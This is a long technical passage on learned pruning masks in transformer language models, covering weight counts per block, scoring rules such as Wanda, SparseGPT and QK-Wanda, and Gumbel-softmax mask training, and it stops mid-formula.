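# What learned masks show about redundancy in the attention and MLP weights of language models

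## The weight matrices of a transformer block and what "redundant" means

Pruning removes weights from a trained neural network, usually by setting them to zero. People prune language models to save memory and computation, since these models can have billions of weights. A pruned model predicts text a little worse than the original, and sometimes much worse, so most research on pruning tries to find the weights whose removal does the least damage. A mask is an array that records this choice, with a one for each weight that is kept and a zero for each weight that is removed.

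When a training procedure can cut weights from anywhere in a model, under a single limit on the total, the resulting mask is also a clue to where the model can spare weights. Most of a language model's weights are in the attention and MLP sublayers of its blocks, and studies disagree about which of the two is more redundant. They disagree partly because the sublayers differ greatly in size, by amounts that vary between models, and partly because researchers use "redundant" to mean several things.

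### The seven matrices

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a machine-translation model. Today's language models keep its stack of identically shaped blocks, each with an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, which many papers call a feed-forward network, or FFN. The model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, by a vector of $d$ numbers called its hidden state. Each sublayer computes a new vector of the same length, and a residual connection adds that vector to the hidden state. If pruning removes a whole sublayer, the hidden state passes on unchanged, and the next sublayer still receives an input of the right shape.

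The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. Write the hidden states of a text as the rows of a matrix $X$. Three weight matrices turn $X$ into queries, keys and values, and a fourth maps the result back:

$$Q = XW_Q,\quad K = XW_K,\quad V = XW_V,\qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\,W_O$$

Each entry of $QK^\top$ is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, and it scores how much the second token matters to the first. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query vector, keeps the scores from growing with that length: the dot product of two vectors whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, has variance $d_k$. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive coefficients that sum to one, and the sublayer averages the value vectors with those coefficients. Papers often call the coefficients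 "attention weights", but the model computes them afresh for every text. The stored weights, which pruning can remove, are the entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, the Q, K, V and O projections. (An "attention mask", which blocks a token from attending to later ones, is likewise unrelated to a mask over weights.)

In practice several attention heads run side by side, each with its own slice of the four matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of width 64 for a hidden state of 512 numbers.

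The MLP sublayer works on each token separately. Its 2017 version had two matrices with a simple nonlinearity between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with three, in which one branch multiplies the other entry by entry:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Here $\odot$ is the entry-by-entry product and $\sigma$ a smooth nonlinear function. The design is called SwiGLU when $\sigma$ is the Swish function and GEGLU when it is the GELU function. The three projections are now commonly called gate, up and down, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). Shazeer trained each variant with the same number of weights and found that SwiGLU lowered the logarithm of the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1.677 to 1.636. He had no explanation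 for the improvement. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts.

### Shared keys and values

In full multi-head attention, the original design, every query head has its own key head and value head. This uses a lot of memory and bandwidth when a model generates text, because the hardware must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens and load them again at every step. Multi-query attention reduces this load by having all the query heads share one key head and one value head, but it somewhat lowers quality. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) later proposed grouped-query attention, an intermediate design that divides the $H$ query heads into $G$ groups, each sharing one key head and one value head. It is the same as full multi-head attention when $G = H$ and multi-query attention when $G = 1$.

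*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key-value head, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28 and 4, so seven do. Within the LLaMA-2 family, the 7B model uses full multi-head attention and the 70B model uses grouped-query attention with 8 key-value heads, which *Attention Satisfies* (2023) attributes to the memory that stored keys and values take up in large models. Grouped-query attention shrinks $W_K$ and $W_V$ by the factor $H/G$ and leaves the sizes of $W_Q$ and $W_O$ unchanged.

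### Counting the weights of a block

A copy of LLaMA-2 7B's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, an MLP inner width of 11,008, and 32 query heads with 32 key-value heads. *Transform Llama config to Gemv scale*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, quotes the same numbers from the original file. Each head has width 4,096 / 32 = 128, and the 32 query slices side by side make $W_Q$ a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16,777,216 weights. K, V and O have the same shape, so attention has about 67.1 million weights. The gate and up matrices each map 4,096 numbers to 11,008, and the down matrix maps 11,008 back to 4,096. Each of the three has 45,088,768 weights, so the MLP has about 135.3 million, or 67% of the block's 202.4 million.

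The MLP's two-thirds share of the weights dates to the original 2017 transformer. Its MLP had an inner width of $4d$, so the two MLP matrices held $8d^2$ weights, against $4d^2$ for attention. When Shazeer added a third matrix, he cut the inner width by a third, to $8d/3$, to keep the count constant. LLaMA-2 7B stays close to this, with an inner width of $2.69d$.

Later models moved away from this design. According to the copy of its file on Hugging Face, LLaMA-3.1 8B has the same hidden size and 32 query heads as LLaMA-2 7B, but only 8 key-value heads, so K and V have 4.2 million weights each instead of 16.8 million. Its MLP is also wider (14,336), so gate, up and down have 58.7 million weights each. Together, these changes raise the MLP's share of the block to 81%. In LLaMA-2 7B, sharing keys and values alone would have raised that share to 76%, and widening the MLP alone would have raised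 it to 72%.

| Model | Hidden state | MLP inner width | Query heads / key-value heads | Attention weights per block | MLP weights per block | MLP's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4,096 | 11,008 | 32 / 32 | 67.1 million | 135.3 million | 67% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 32 / 8 | 41.9 million | 176.2 million | 81% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32 / 8 | 10.5 million | 50.3 million | 83% |
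| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 896 | 4,864 | 14 / 2 | 1.8 million | 13.1 million | 88% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1,152 | 6,912 | 4 / 1 | 2.9 million | 23.9 million | 89% |

The counts cover only the seven matrices and leave out embeddings, normalisation and any bias terms. According to the models' configuration files on Hugging Face, LLaMA-3.2 1B has four query heads to each key head, like its larger relative, and an MLP four times as wide as the hidden state. Qwen-2.5 0.5B has seven query heads to each key head and an MLP 5.4 times as wide as the hidden state. Gemma-3 1B has a fixed head width of 256, so its four query heads span 1,024 dimensions instead of the hidden state's 1,152, and its gate uses GELU.

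If the inner width is $m$ times the hidden state, and $q$ query heads share each key-value pair, the MLP's share in the first four models is

$$\frac{3m}{3m + 2 + 2/q}$$

The three small models in the table all lie above the two large ones, so comparing small with large models in this set also means comparing blocks of different shapes. The difference is largest for K and V, which together hold 17% of a block's weights in LLaMA-2 7B and 1.5% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. A mask that removes nothing from K and V therefore rules out many possible removals in LLaMA-2 7B but very few in Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

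### Pruning rate and share of the cut

A mask $M$ has the same shape as its weight matrix $W$, and the pruned model computes with $M \odot W$. *PATCH* (Hourri, Mozaffari and Mehri Dehnavi, 2025) follows the usual convention that an entry of 1 keeps a weight and an entry of 0 prunes it. During mask training, entries may lie between 0 and 1.

Let matrix $i$ have $n_i$ weights, of which the mask removes $c_i$. Its pruning rate is $r_i = c_i/n_i$, and its share of the cut is $s_i = c_i/C$, where $C$ is the number of weights removed from the whole model. A global budget fixes $C$ but leaves open the allocation, which is how the removed weights are distributed across matrices and layers. With a per-matrix budget, the researcher sets every $r_i$ in advance, so the mask can show which weights within a matrix are dispensable but not which matrices are.

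People often report either a component's share of the removed weights or its pruning rate, then draw the conclusion that belongs to the other. Suppose a block has 200 weights in attention and 800 in the MLP, and a mask removes 80 from attention and 220 from the MLP. The MLP accounts for 73% of the removed weights, but it has lost only 27.5% of its own weights, while attention has lost 40%. The MLP would therefore look like the redundant half in a chart of where the removed weights came from, but like the half to protect in a chart of pruning rates.

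The two figures are tied together by the sizes in the table above. With $N$ weights in the whole model and an overall pruning rate $r = C/N$,

$$\frac{r_i}{r} = \frac{s_i}{n_i/N}$$

A matrix loses more than the average fraction of its weights exactly when its share of the removed weights exceeds its share of all the weights. Suppose a paper reports that 80% of the removed weights came from MLPs. In LLaMA-2 7B, the MLP's pruning rate would then be 1.2 times the average and attention's would be 0.6 times. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the MLP's would be 0.9 times the average and attention's 1.6 times. The share of removed weights shows where the memory savings come from, but the pruning rate is a better guide to redundancy because it also accounts for each component's share of all the weights.

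### The text behind a mask, and the measure of damage

Scoring or training a mask requires text, called calibration data, and the amount varies widely between methods. Hourri and colleagues gave the scoring methods in their comparison 128 samples from C4, a collection of web text. They trained their own masks on about 2.1 billion tokens from another collection, SlimPajama, over 2,000 steps with batches of 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. The mask stays fixed after calibration, which Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call static pruning in *Beyond FLOPs*. Dynamic pruning skips different computations for different inputs.

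The usual measure of damage is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

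Perplexity is useful for comparing a pruned model with its unpruned original, but it is unreliable for much else. Hourri and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and found that unpruned LLaMA-3.1 8B did worse than unpruned LLaMA-2 7B (5.84 versus 5.12), although it averaged higher on their eight question-answering and reasoning tasks (60.3% versus 54.6%). A likely reason is that the two models split text into tokens differently. The LLaMA-3 vocabulary is about four times as large as LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, so a LLaMA-3 token covers more text and is harder to predict. The change in perplexity after pruning is therefore more informative across model families than the perplexity itself.

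### What a single decision removes

Masks also differ in their smallest unit, which ranges from a single weight to millions of weights kept or removed together. The sizes below are for LLaMA-2 7B.

| Unit | What one decision covers | Weights covered |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | one entry of one matrix | 1 |
| 2:4 pattern | which two of four neighbouring weights become zero | 4 |
| Tile or group | a rectangle inside one matrix | 16,384 for a 128 × 128 tile |
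| MLP neuron | one column of gate, one column of up, one row of down | 12,288 |
| Attention head | 128 columns each of Q, K and V, and 128 rows of O | 2.1 million |
| Attention sublayer | Q, K, V and O | 67.1 million |
| MLP sublayer | gate, up and down | 135.3 million |

Hardware explains most of the variety. Mozaffari's doctoral thesis, *Compression Trinity* (2026), explains that removing single weights damages a model least but leaves the surviving weights scattered, while graphics processors are built for regular blocks of numbers. Removing whole rows or columns suits the processors but hurts accuracy. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise. Recent NVIDIA chips store the two surviving weights in each group of four with a small index of their positions and skip the multiplications by zero, which doubles the theoretical peak speed. However, using 2:4 sparsity everywhere fixes each matrix's pruning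 rate at 50%, which limits its use for studying how pruning is allocated across matrices. Hourri and colleagues loosened this constraint by deciding for each 128 × 128 tile whether to keep it whole or apply the 2:4 pattern.

Heads and neurons span several matrices because of how the matrices feed one another. If a mask zeroes column $j$ of the up projection, entry $j$ of the product inside the MLP is zero for every token, whatever the gate computes. Column $j$ of the gate and row $j$ of the down projection then have no effect, so a method can delete all three. Hu and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which removing an output of one matrix makes the matching input of the next matrix useless, whereas 2:4 patterns along the inputs do not spread to other matrices. In grouped-query attention, a method can remove a query head and keep its key and value heads, as long as other query heads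 in the group still use them.

The unit a mask removes limits what the mask can show. A mask over full heads cannot show whether Q is easier to prune than K, because both lose the same columns. A mask over whole sublayers can only prune 0% or 100% of each half of a block. Even tiles are coarse in a small model. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the 896 × 128 K matrix has only seven tiles, while each of the three MLP matrices has 266.

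### Redundancy as removability

For pruning, a part of a model is redundant to the extent that removing weights from it causes little increase in the model's error, under a stated budget, pattern and dataset. Let $L$ be the model's average prediction error on that dataset, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The increase is $L(M \odot W) - L(W)$, where $M$ is the best mask that the budget and pattern allow within that part.

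Whether a weight matrix is redundant depends on how much of it is removed, in what pattern, and whether the remaining weights can be retrained. A model may lose a tenth of a matrix's weights without harm but do much worse after losing a second tenth. It may tolerate the removal of half the weights chosen individually, but not of a single whole column. Ainslie and colleagues tested redundancy with retraining. They took a trained T5 XXL, an encoder-decoder model with full multi-head attention, averaged its key and value heads down to eight groups, and trained it further for 5% of the original number of steps. Its average score over seven datasets went from 47.2 to 47.1. With a single group it fell to 46.6. So with some retraining, most of the separate key and value heads were dispensable. A mask over frozen weights is a much harsher test of the same matrices, and a model that had grouped-query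 attention from the start may no longer have this redundancy in K and V.

Removability differs from duplication, where two parts do the same job. If two heads compute the same thing, deleting either one does not hurt the model's performance, but deleting both hurts it a lot. Each head is therefore removable alone, though the pair is not. A part can also be removable without having a duplicate, since it may contribute little for its size.

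Disuse is another kind of redundancy. If an MLP neuron's gate stays near zero on every token of the calibration data, a mask can remove the neuron with almost no effect on the model's output for that data. The neuron may still be active on other text, such as Korean or computer code when the calibration data is all English prose. Pruning methods don't distinguish between duplicated, idle and merely unimportant weights, because removing any of them has little effect on the calibration data.

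Mozaffari uses "redundancy" in yet another sense, for weight matrices of low intrinsic rank, which one can replace with the product of two thin matrices. A matrix can be redundant in this sense even if its entries can't be removed. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries all equal the same nonzero number has rank one, so 8,192 numbers can store it exactly, but setting half its entries to zero changes its outputs badly.

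Hourri and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model that absorb most of the pruning hold more redundancy. A simple argument supports this inference. Suppose the damage from pruning is a sum $\sum_i D_i(c_i)$ of separate damages, one for each matrix, and a method picks the $c_i$ to minimise the sum while $\sum_i c_i = C$. At the best allocation, the derivative $D_i'(c_i)$ is the same for every matrix except those that the mask leaves whole or prunes to their limit. The last weight removed from each of the other matrices therefore does equal damage, and the matrices with high pruning rates are those where damage builds up slowly relative to their size. The argument assumes that training came close to the best allocation and that the damages add up. Duplication violates the second assumption. If a head in one block and an MLP neuron in another can stand in for each other, a mask may remove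 either, and the choice could depend only on the mask's starting values.

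## What scoring rules find without training a mask

A scoring rule gives each weight a number that estimates how much damage its removal would do, and the pruning method then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. This takes little compute because it requires no mask training. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruning LLaMA-2 7B with SparseGPT, a widely used scoring method, took 15 minutes on one GPU. The popular scores measure damage to the output of a single matrix, so scores from different matrices are hard to compare. If they accurately measured damage to the whole model, sorting all the weights by score would come close to solving the allocation problem, and a trained mask would add little.

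### Three scores

The oldest rule removes the smallest weights and ignores what flows through them. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that connects input $i$ of a matrix to output $j$, and let $X_{:,i}$ be the column of values that input $i$ takes over all the calibration tokens. Removing $W_{ij}$ changes output $j$ by $-W_{ij}X_{:,i}$, and the length of that vector is the Wanda score, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023:

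$$S^{\text{Wanda}}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_{:,i}\rVert_2$$

Ilin and Richtárik (2026) point out in *QK-WANDA* that this is the exact error when only one weight is removed. It is only an approximation when many are removed, because their errors can cancel or reinforce each other.

SparseGPT, by Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh, also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for each removal. Xiong, Liu and colleagues, in *D2Prune*, trace its formulas to Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from 1993. With $H = X^\top X$, which records how strongly the inputs vary together, the score and the adjustment to the weights of output $j$ are

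$$S^{\text{SparseGPT}}_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{(H^{-1})_{ii}},\qquad \Delta W_{:,j} = -\frac{W_{ij}}{(H^{-1})_{ii}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,i}$$

The square of Wanda's score is $W_{ij}^2H_{ii}$, so the two rules agree when the inputs are uncorrelated. They differ when one input resembles another, because adjusting the weight on the second input can then compensate for much of the effect of removing the weight on the first.

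In this made-up example, all three rules give different results. One output has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose values over three calibration tokens are (3, 4, 0), (8, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 2), respectively.

| | Input *a* | Input *b* | Input *c* | First weight to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | *b* |
| Norm of the input | 5 | 10 | 2 | |
| Wanda score | 7.5 | 10 | 6 | *c* |
| SparseGPT score (square root) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6 | *a* |

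Because inputs *a* and *b* rise and fall together, SparseGPT can compensate for deleting the weight on *a* by raising the weight on *b* from 1 to 1.72. This reduces the output error from 7.5 to 2.1.

On real models, the choice of scoring rule matters a great deal. In *Maximum Redundancy Pruning*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pruned LLaMA-2 7B uniformly to 50% sparsity. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 16.03 when weights were scored by size, to 6.92 with Wanda and to 7.00 with SparseGPT. At 70% sparsity, it was 49,911 with weight size, 80.40 with Wanda and 27.52 with SparseGPT.

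SparseGPT's lead at 70% sparsity probably comes mostly from adjusting the surviving weights rather than from picking better weights to remove. Xiong and colleagues used a variant of the SparseGPT score on the same model at the same sparsity and got a perplexity of 81.62 when they left the surviving weights unchanged, hardly better than Wanda's 84.92 in their runs. Perplexity was 23.45 when they adjusted the surviving weights in every matrix, and lowest, at 21.10, when they adjusted those in every matrix except V.

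### Why a fixed rate hides the allocation

Wanda and SparseGPT normally prune one matrix at a time and remove the same fraction of weights from each. Under this per-matrix budget, described earlier, each matrix's share of the removed weights depends only on its size, whatever the scores are.

Wanda usually applies an even stricter quota, removing the same fraction of the weights that feed each output. A useless attention head therefore loses the same fraction of its query weights as a vital one.

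Gao and colleagues ranked all the weights together under one threshold, using Wanda's scores at 70% sparsity, and the result was much worse than uniform pruning. Perplexity was 5,016 instead of 80.40 on LLaMA-2 7B, and 13,792 instead of 163 on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model.

One reason is that scores from different matrices are not in the same units. Multiplying every weight in $W_Q$ by 10 and every weight in $W_K$ by 0.1 leaves the product $QK^\top$, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. But it makes the scores in Q ten times larger and those in K ten times smaller, both for weight size and for Wanda. A single threshold would then remove most of K and little of Q. The same rescaling works on V and O, and on the up and down projections of the MLP. An allocation that depends on these arbitrary scales is not evidence of redundancy.

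### One threshold over OPT-125M

A score for global ranking should estimate the change in the model's own prediction error. Jang and colleagues built such a score into BEST, a method that prunes a model gradually while training continues. For a weight $w_i$ it is

$$s_i = \tfrac12\,\hat v_i\,w_i^2$$

where $\hat v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser already keeps during training. The squared gradient stands in for the curvature of the error, which would be too expensive to compute for billions of weights. This score passes the rescaling test, at least with exact gradients: if a matrix grows by a factor of 10 and its partner shrinks to compensate, its gradients shrink by the same factor, and the product stays the same.

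BEST trains for 4,000 steps. During the first half it recomputes the mask 50 times from the current weights, raising the sparsity each time, and then it freezes the mask and trains the survivors. To test the choice of score and threshold, Jang and colleagues used OPT-125M, a small model whose MLP has two matrices, as in the 2017 transformer. These are its WikiText-2 perplexities at 90% sparsity:

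| Score | Separate threshold per matrix | One global threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 47.62 | 54.79 |
| Weight times gradient | 56.32 | 54.30 |
| BEST's second-order score | 44.49 | 43.84 |

Ranking weights globally worsened pruning by weight size but improved the other two scoring rules. Pruning by weight size did worse because it removed too many weights from V and O. At 90% sparsity, this was most severe in the early blocks, while Q and K stayed relatively dense. V and O were already nearly empty at 70% sparsity. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the weight distributions, which differ widely between matrices in the early blocks and become more alike in later ones. A single threshold can therefore remove every weight from a matrix of small weights while removing only some from a matrix of large ones. If V or O is empty, the attention sublayer outputs zero, whatever remains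 of Q and K.

The two gradient-based scores spread the pruning more evenly, so Q and K looked important under weight size largely because of their scale. Any allocation chart based on magnitudes could mislead in the same way, but this result does not show whether attention or the MLP is more redundant.

Free allocation lowered BEST's perplexity by only 0.65, probably because retraining lets the surviving weights adapt to a poor allocation. On LLaMA-2 7B at 70% sparsity, Jang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 69.91 for Wanda alone, 8.06 for Wanda followed by training, and 7.52 for BEST. Replacing BEST's global threshold with ATP, which changes the pruning rate from block to block in equal steps, raised perplexity on OPT-125M at 90% sparsity to 45.28, slightly worse than with uniform rates.

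Perplexity does not capture the full damage, though. At 70% sparsity, BEST raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B-Base only from 6.93 to 9.00, but cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, from 88% to 28%.

### Which layers look sensitive depends on the score

Researchers can also look for redundancy by pruning one block at a time and measuring how much performance the model loses. Gao and colleagues did this using both weight size and Wanda, and found that the two methods ranked the blocks' sensitivity differently. In OPT-6.7B, pruning block 2 by Wanda's scores lowered average accuracy over seven tasks by 12.8 points, while pruning block 31 lowered it by 0.8. Pruning the same blocks by weight size lowered it by 3.6 and 3.9 points respectively, making block 31 the more sensitive one. They reported that such reversals occurred at a rate of 21% in LLaMA-2 7B and 23% in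 both Baichuan-7B and OPT-6.7B.

This makes sense if part of a block's measured sensitivity comes from errors in the scoring rule. Redundancy, as defined earlier, depends on the best mask the budget allows. A scoring rule usually gives a worse mask, so a block can look fragile just because the rule removed the wrong weights there.

Gao and colleagues then used each score to set its own pruning rates. They defined an outlier as a weight whose Wanda score is more than five times the average, and measured a block's redundancy as its fraction of non-outliers. Starting from uniform pruning, they repeatedly pruned the most redundant block a little more and recalculated. With Wanda on LLaMA-2 7B at 70% sparsity, this gave a perplexity of 23.54, compared with 80.40 for uniform pruning and 30.47 for OWL, an earlier rule that also sets rates from outliers. Hourri and colleagues compared OWL with their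 trained masks.

Despite the reversals, Wanda kept most of its gain over uniform pruning with rates found for another score. Its perplexity rose from 23.54 with its own rates to 25.61 with those found for SparseGPT and 26.84 with those found for weight size. The method sets one rate for each block, so its results can't be used to compare attention with the MLP, or Q with K.

### Why Q and K should share a budget

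The attention coefficients depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product

$$QK^\top = XW_QW_K^\top X^\top$$

An error in Q matters only to the extent that K picks it up. Ilin and Richtárik turn this into a score. Removing the weight $(W_Q)_{ij}$ from one head, with everything else fixed, changes column $j$ of $Q$ by $-(W_Q)_{ij}X_{:,i}$, and so changes the product by

$$-(W_Q)_{ij}\,X_{:,i}\,K_{:,j}^\top$$

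This is one column vector times one row vector, so its squared size is the product of their squared lengths:

$$S^Q_{ij} = (W_Q)_{ij}^2\,\lVert X_{:,i}\rVert^2\,\lVert K_{:,j}\rVert^2,\qquad S^K_{ij} = (W_K)_{ij}^2\,\lVert X_{:,i}\rVert^2\,\lVert Q_{:,j}\rVert^2$$

The score for a query weight is Wanda's squared score times the strength of the matching key coordinate, and the score for a key weight uses the matching query coordinate. If coordinate $j$ of the keys is close to zero for every token, the query weights that feed coordinate $j$ contribute almost nothing, however large they are. Both scores measure damage to the product of queries and keys, so Q and K weights can be ranked together and pruned with one threshold. Scaling Q up and K down by the same factor doesn't change the scores.

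In grouped-query attention, a key weight affects every query head in its group, so its score uses the sum of $\lVert Q_{:,j}\rVert^2$ over those heads. With four similar query heads per key head, removing a key weight causes about four times as much squared error as it would with one.

QK-Wanda's extra factor is the same for all weights that feed one output, so under Wanda's usual quota per output, the two methods remove the same weights. They can only differ if that quota is removed, and Ilin and Richtárik replaced it with a shared budget for all the Q and K weights in a block.

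They tested this on 15 models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B up to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and left every other matrix whole. Q and K hold only 4% to 16% of these models' parameters, so "80% sparsity" here means a small cut overall. Across nine sparsity levels, QK-Wanda had lower WikiText-2 perplexity than Wanda in 103 of 135 comparisons. The gains at 80% were largest in the Llama-2 family, where average accuracy over seven tasks rose by 5 to 8 points; on TinyLlama it rose by 0.8. The largest models show both the success and the failure, here in WikiText-2 perplexity at 80%:

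| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, quota per output | Wanda, quota per matrix | QK-Wanda, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 4.55 | 4.13 | 3.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.87 | 4.55 | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.81 | 4.98 | 17.69 | 18.89 |

QK-Wanda gave worse perplexity than Wanda at 80% sparsity in all four Llama 3 models (1B, 3B, 8B and 70B). This happened in the 70B model even though QK-Wanda preserved the products better, with an error of 3.27% against Wanda's 5.27%. The third and fourth columns suggest that the trouble starts with removing the quota per output, since Llama-3.1-70B deteriorated badly when Wanda's own scores were ranked across a whole matrix, before the new score was introduced. The Llama 3 models seem to need the even spread that the quota enforces. Accuracy suffered less, with Llama-3.1-70B scoring only 0.7 points lower under QK-Wanda than under Wanda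 and Llama-3.1-8B scoring 1.0 points higher.

The shared budget also allows different amounts of pruning in Q and K. At 50% sparsity, Llama-2 7B, which uses full multi-head attention, lost 48% of its Q weights and 52% of its K weights on average. Llama-2-70B, where eight query heads share each key head, lost 53% of Q and only 28% of K. K holds about 11% of the two matrices' combined weights in that model but accounted for about 6% of the weights removed. This fits the earlier suggestion that grouped-query attention leaves less redundancy in K.

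Ilin and Richtárik pruned all seven matrices by 50%, using QK-Wanda for Q and K and ordinary Wanda for the rest. Perplexity fell only slightly, from 11.52 to 11.22 on TinyLlama and from 6.89 to 6.84 on Llama-2 7B.

### The same pairs in trained sparse models

Scores link Q and K by design. In *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, Xia, Lion and colleagues (2026) found the same link in models without building it in. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch and pushed each weight matrix towards the sum of a low-rank part and a sparse part. They applied the sparsity penalty to each matrix separately.

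Heads with a larger fraction of nonzero weights in the sparse part of Q also tend to have a larger fraction in the sparse part of K. Across the 32 heads in a layer, the two fractions had an average correlation of 0.97. For V and O it was 0.98. When the sparse part had to consist of whole 64 × 64 blocks, the correlations were 0.97 for Q and K and 0.91 for V and O. The Q and K masks that GroupMask learns over groups of weights are also correlated.

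V and O form their own product, which would explain their pairing. If the attention coefficients $A$ stay fixed, a head outputs $AXW_VW_O$, so a V weight that feeds coordinate $j$ has no effect when row $j$ of $W_O$ is zero.

Xia and colleagues also compared models trained with different block sizes. Any two of these models shared, on average, about three of their four heads with the densest sparse parts, where chance would give 0.5. Heads have no natural order, so the runs presumably started from the same random weights, and the overlap is weak evidence of which heads would have the densest sparse parts in an independently trained model. The correlations within a layer are stronger evidence, but they describe only the sparse part, and a head whose sparse part is empty can still work through the low-rank part.

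### Pruning only attention or only the MLP

A more direct test is to prune only the attention weights or only the MLP weights. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026) ran this test on two reasoning models, s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B. Test-time scaling means letting a model reason at greater length before it answers, and their main experiments allowed between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning on four sets of maths and science questions. Whether they pruned attention or the MLP made no significant difference to performance.

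Their cuts were light, at 10% and 20% in the main experiments. Qwen3-8B matched or beat its unpruned version at both levels with either weight size or Wanda, so there was little damage to compare. The choice of scoring rule and of pruning rate for each layer mattered more, at least in the weaker model, s1.1-7B. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 64% after a uniform 20% cut by weight size and 81% after the same cut by Wanda. With weight size, its score rose to 80% when the rates were set by LayerIF, a rule that estimates each layer's influence on the model's error.

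If pruning attention or the MLP at the same rate gave the same accuracy, pruning the MLP would still save more memory, because it is the larger sublayer.

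## How a mask is learned

In the tests so far, either a researcher or a formula set how much each matrix would lose. Mask training instead bases this on the model's prediction error. It runs the masked model on text, measures the error, and adjusts the mask to reduce it. The weights usually stay frozen at their original values, so the result is a sub-network of the original model. Unlike in SparseGPT or BEST, the surviving weights can't change to compensate for the missing ones.

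Gradient descent can't learn a mask directly because it needs a slope. Suppose each weight has a score, and the mask keeps the weight if its score is above zero. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 changes neither the mask nor the error, so the gradient is zero. At zero, the mask jumps and no gradient exists. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MaskLLM*, counted 1.6 billion groups of four weights in LLaMA-2 7B, and 2:4 sparsity allows six patterns for each group.

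### Soft choices with noise

Most methods make the choice random and train its probabilities. Let option $k$ have score $\pi_k$ and probability $p_k = e^{\kappa\pi_k}/\sum_j e^{\kappa\pi_j}$, where $\kappa$ is a scale factor. One way to draw from these probabilities is to add a random number $g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$ to each $\kappa\pi_k$, with $u_k$ uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the largest sum. This noise is called Gumbel noise, and the procedure picks option $k$ with probability exactly $p_k$. Picking the largest still has no gradient, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth version:

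$$y_k = \frac{\exp\big((\kappa\pi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\kappa\pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The $y_k$ are positive and sum to one, and at a low temperature $\tau$ nearly all of the total goes to the winner. With two options, keep and drop, and the score for dropping fixed at zero, the formula becomes a Gumbel-sigmoid:

$$y_{\text{keep}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\kappa\pi + g_{\text{keep}} - g_{\text{drop}}}{\tau}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

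A larger scale $\kappa$ changes the probability of keeping a weight, because it makes the scores count for more against the noise. The temperature $\tau$ changes only how close $y$ is to 0 or 1, not which of the two it is closer to. In its runs at 45% sparsity on small models, PATCH raises $\kappa$ from 25 to 350 and lowers $\tau$ from 4 to 0.05. For a score of 0.01 and a noise difference of −1.2, $y$ starts at $\sigma((0.25 - 1.2)/4) = 0.44$, so the mask more than halves the weight. At the end, $y$ is $\sigma((3.5 - 1.2)/0.05)$, which is 1 to many decimal places. The probability of keeping a weight with this score, taken over the noise, rises from 56% to 97%.

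Training has to end with a hard mask because a soft one can meet a budget without removing any weights. If every entry is 0.5, the entries add up to half the number of weights, but all the weights are still there at half their size.

### Six scores for every four weights

MaskLLM gives each group of four neighbouring weights six scores, one for each 2:4 pattern. The soft mask is the average of the six patterns, weighted by the $y_k$. For example, 0.9 on the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0.1 on (1, 0, 1, 0) give (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0). After training, each group takes the pattern with the highest score. The loss is

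$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(M\odot W) - \lambda\,\lVert M\odot W\rVert_2^2$$

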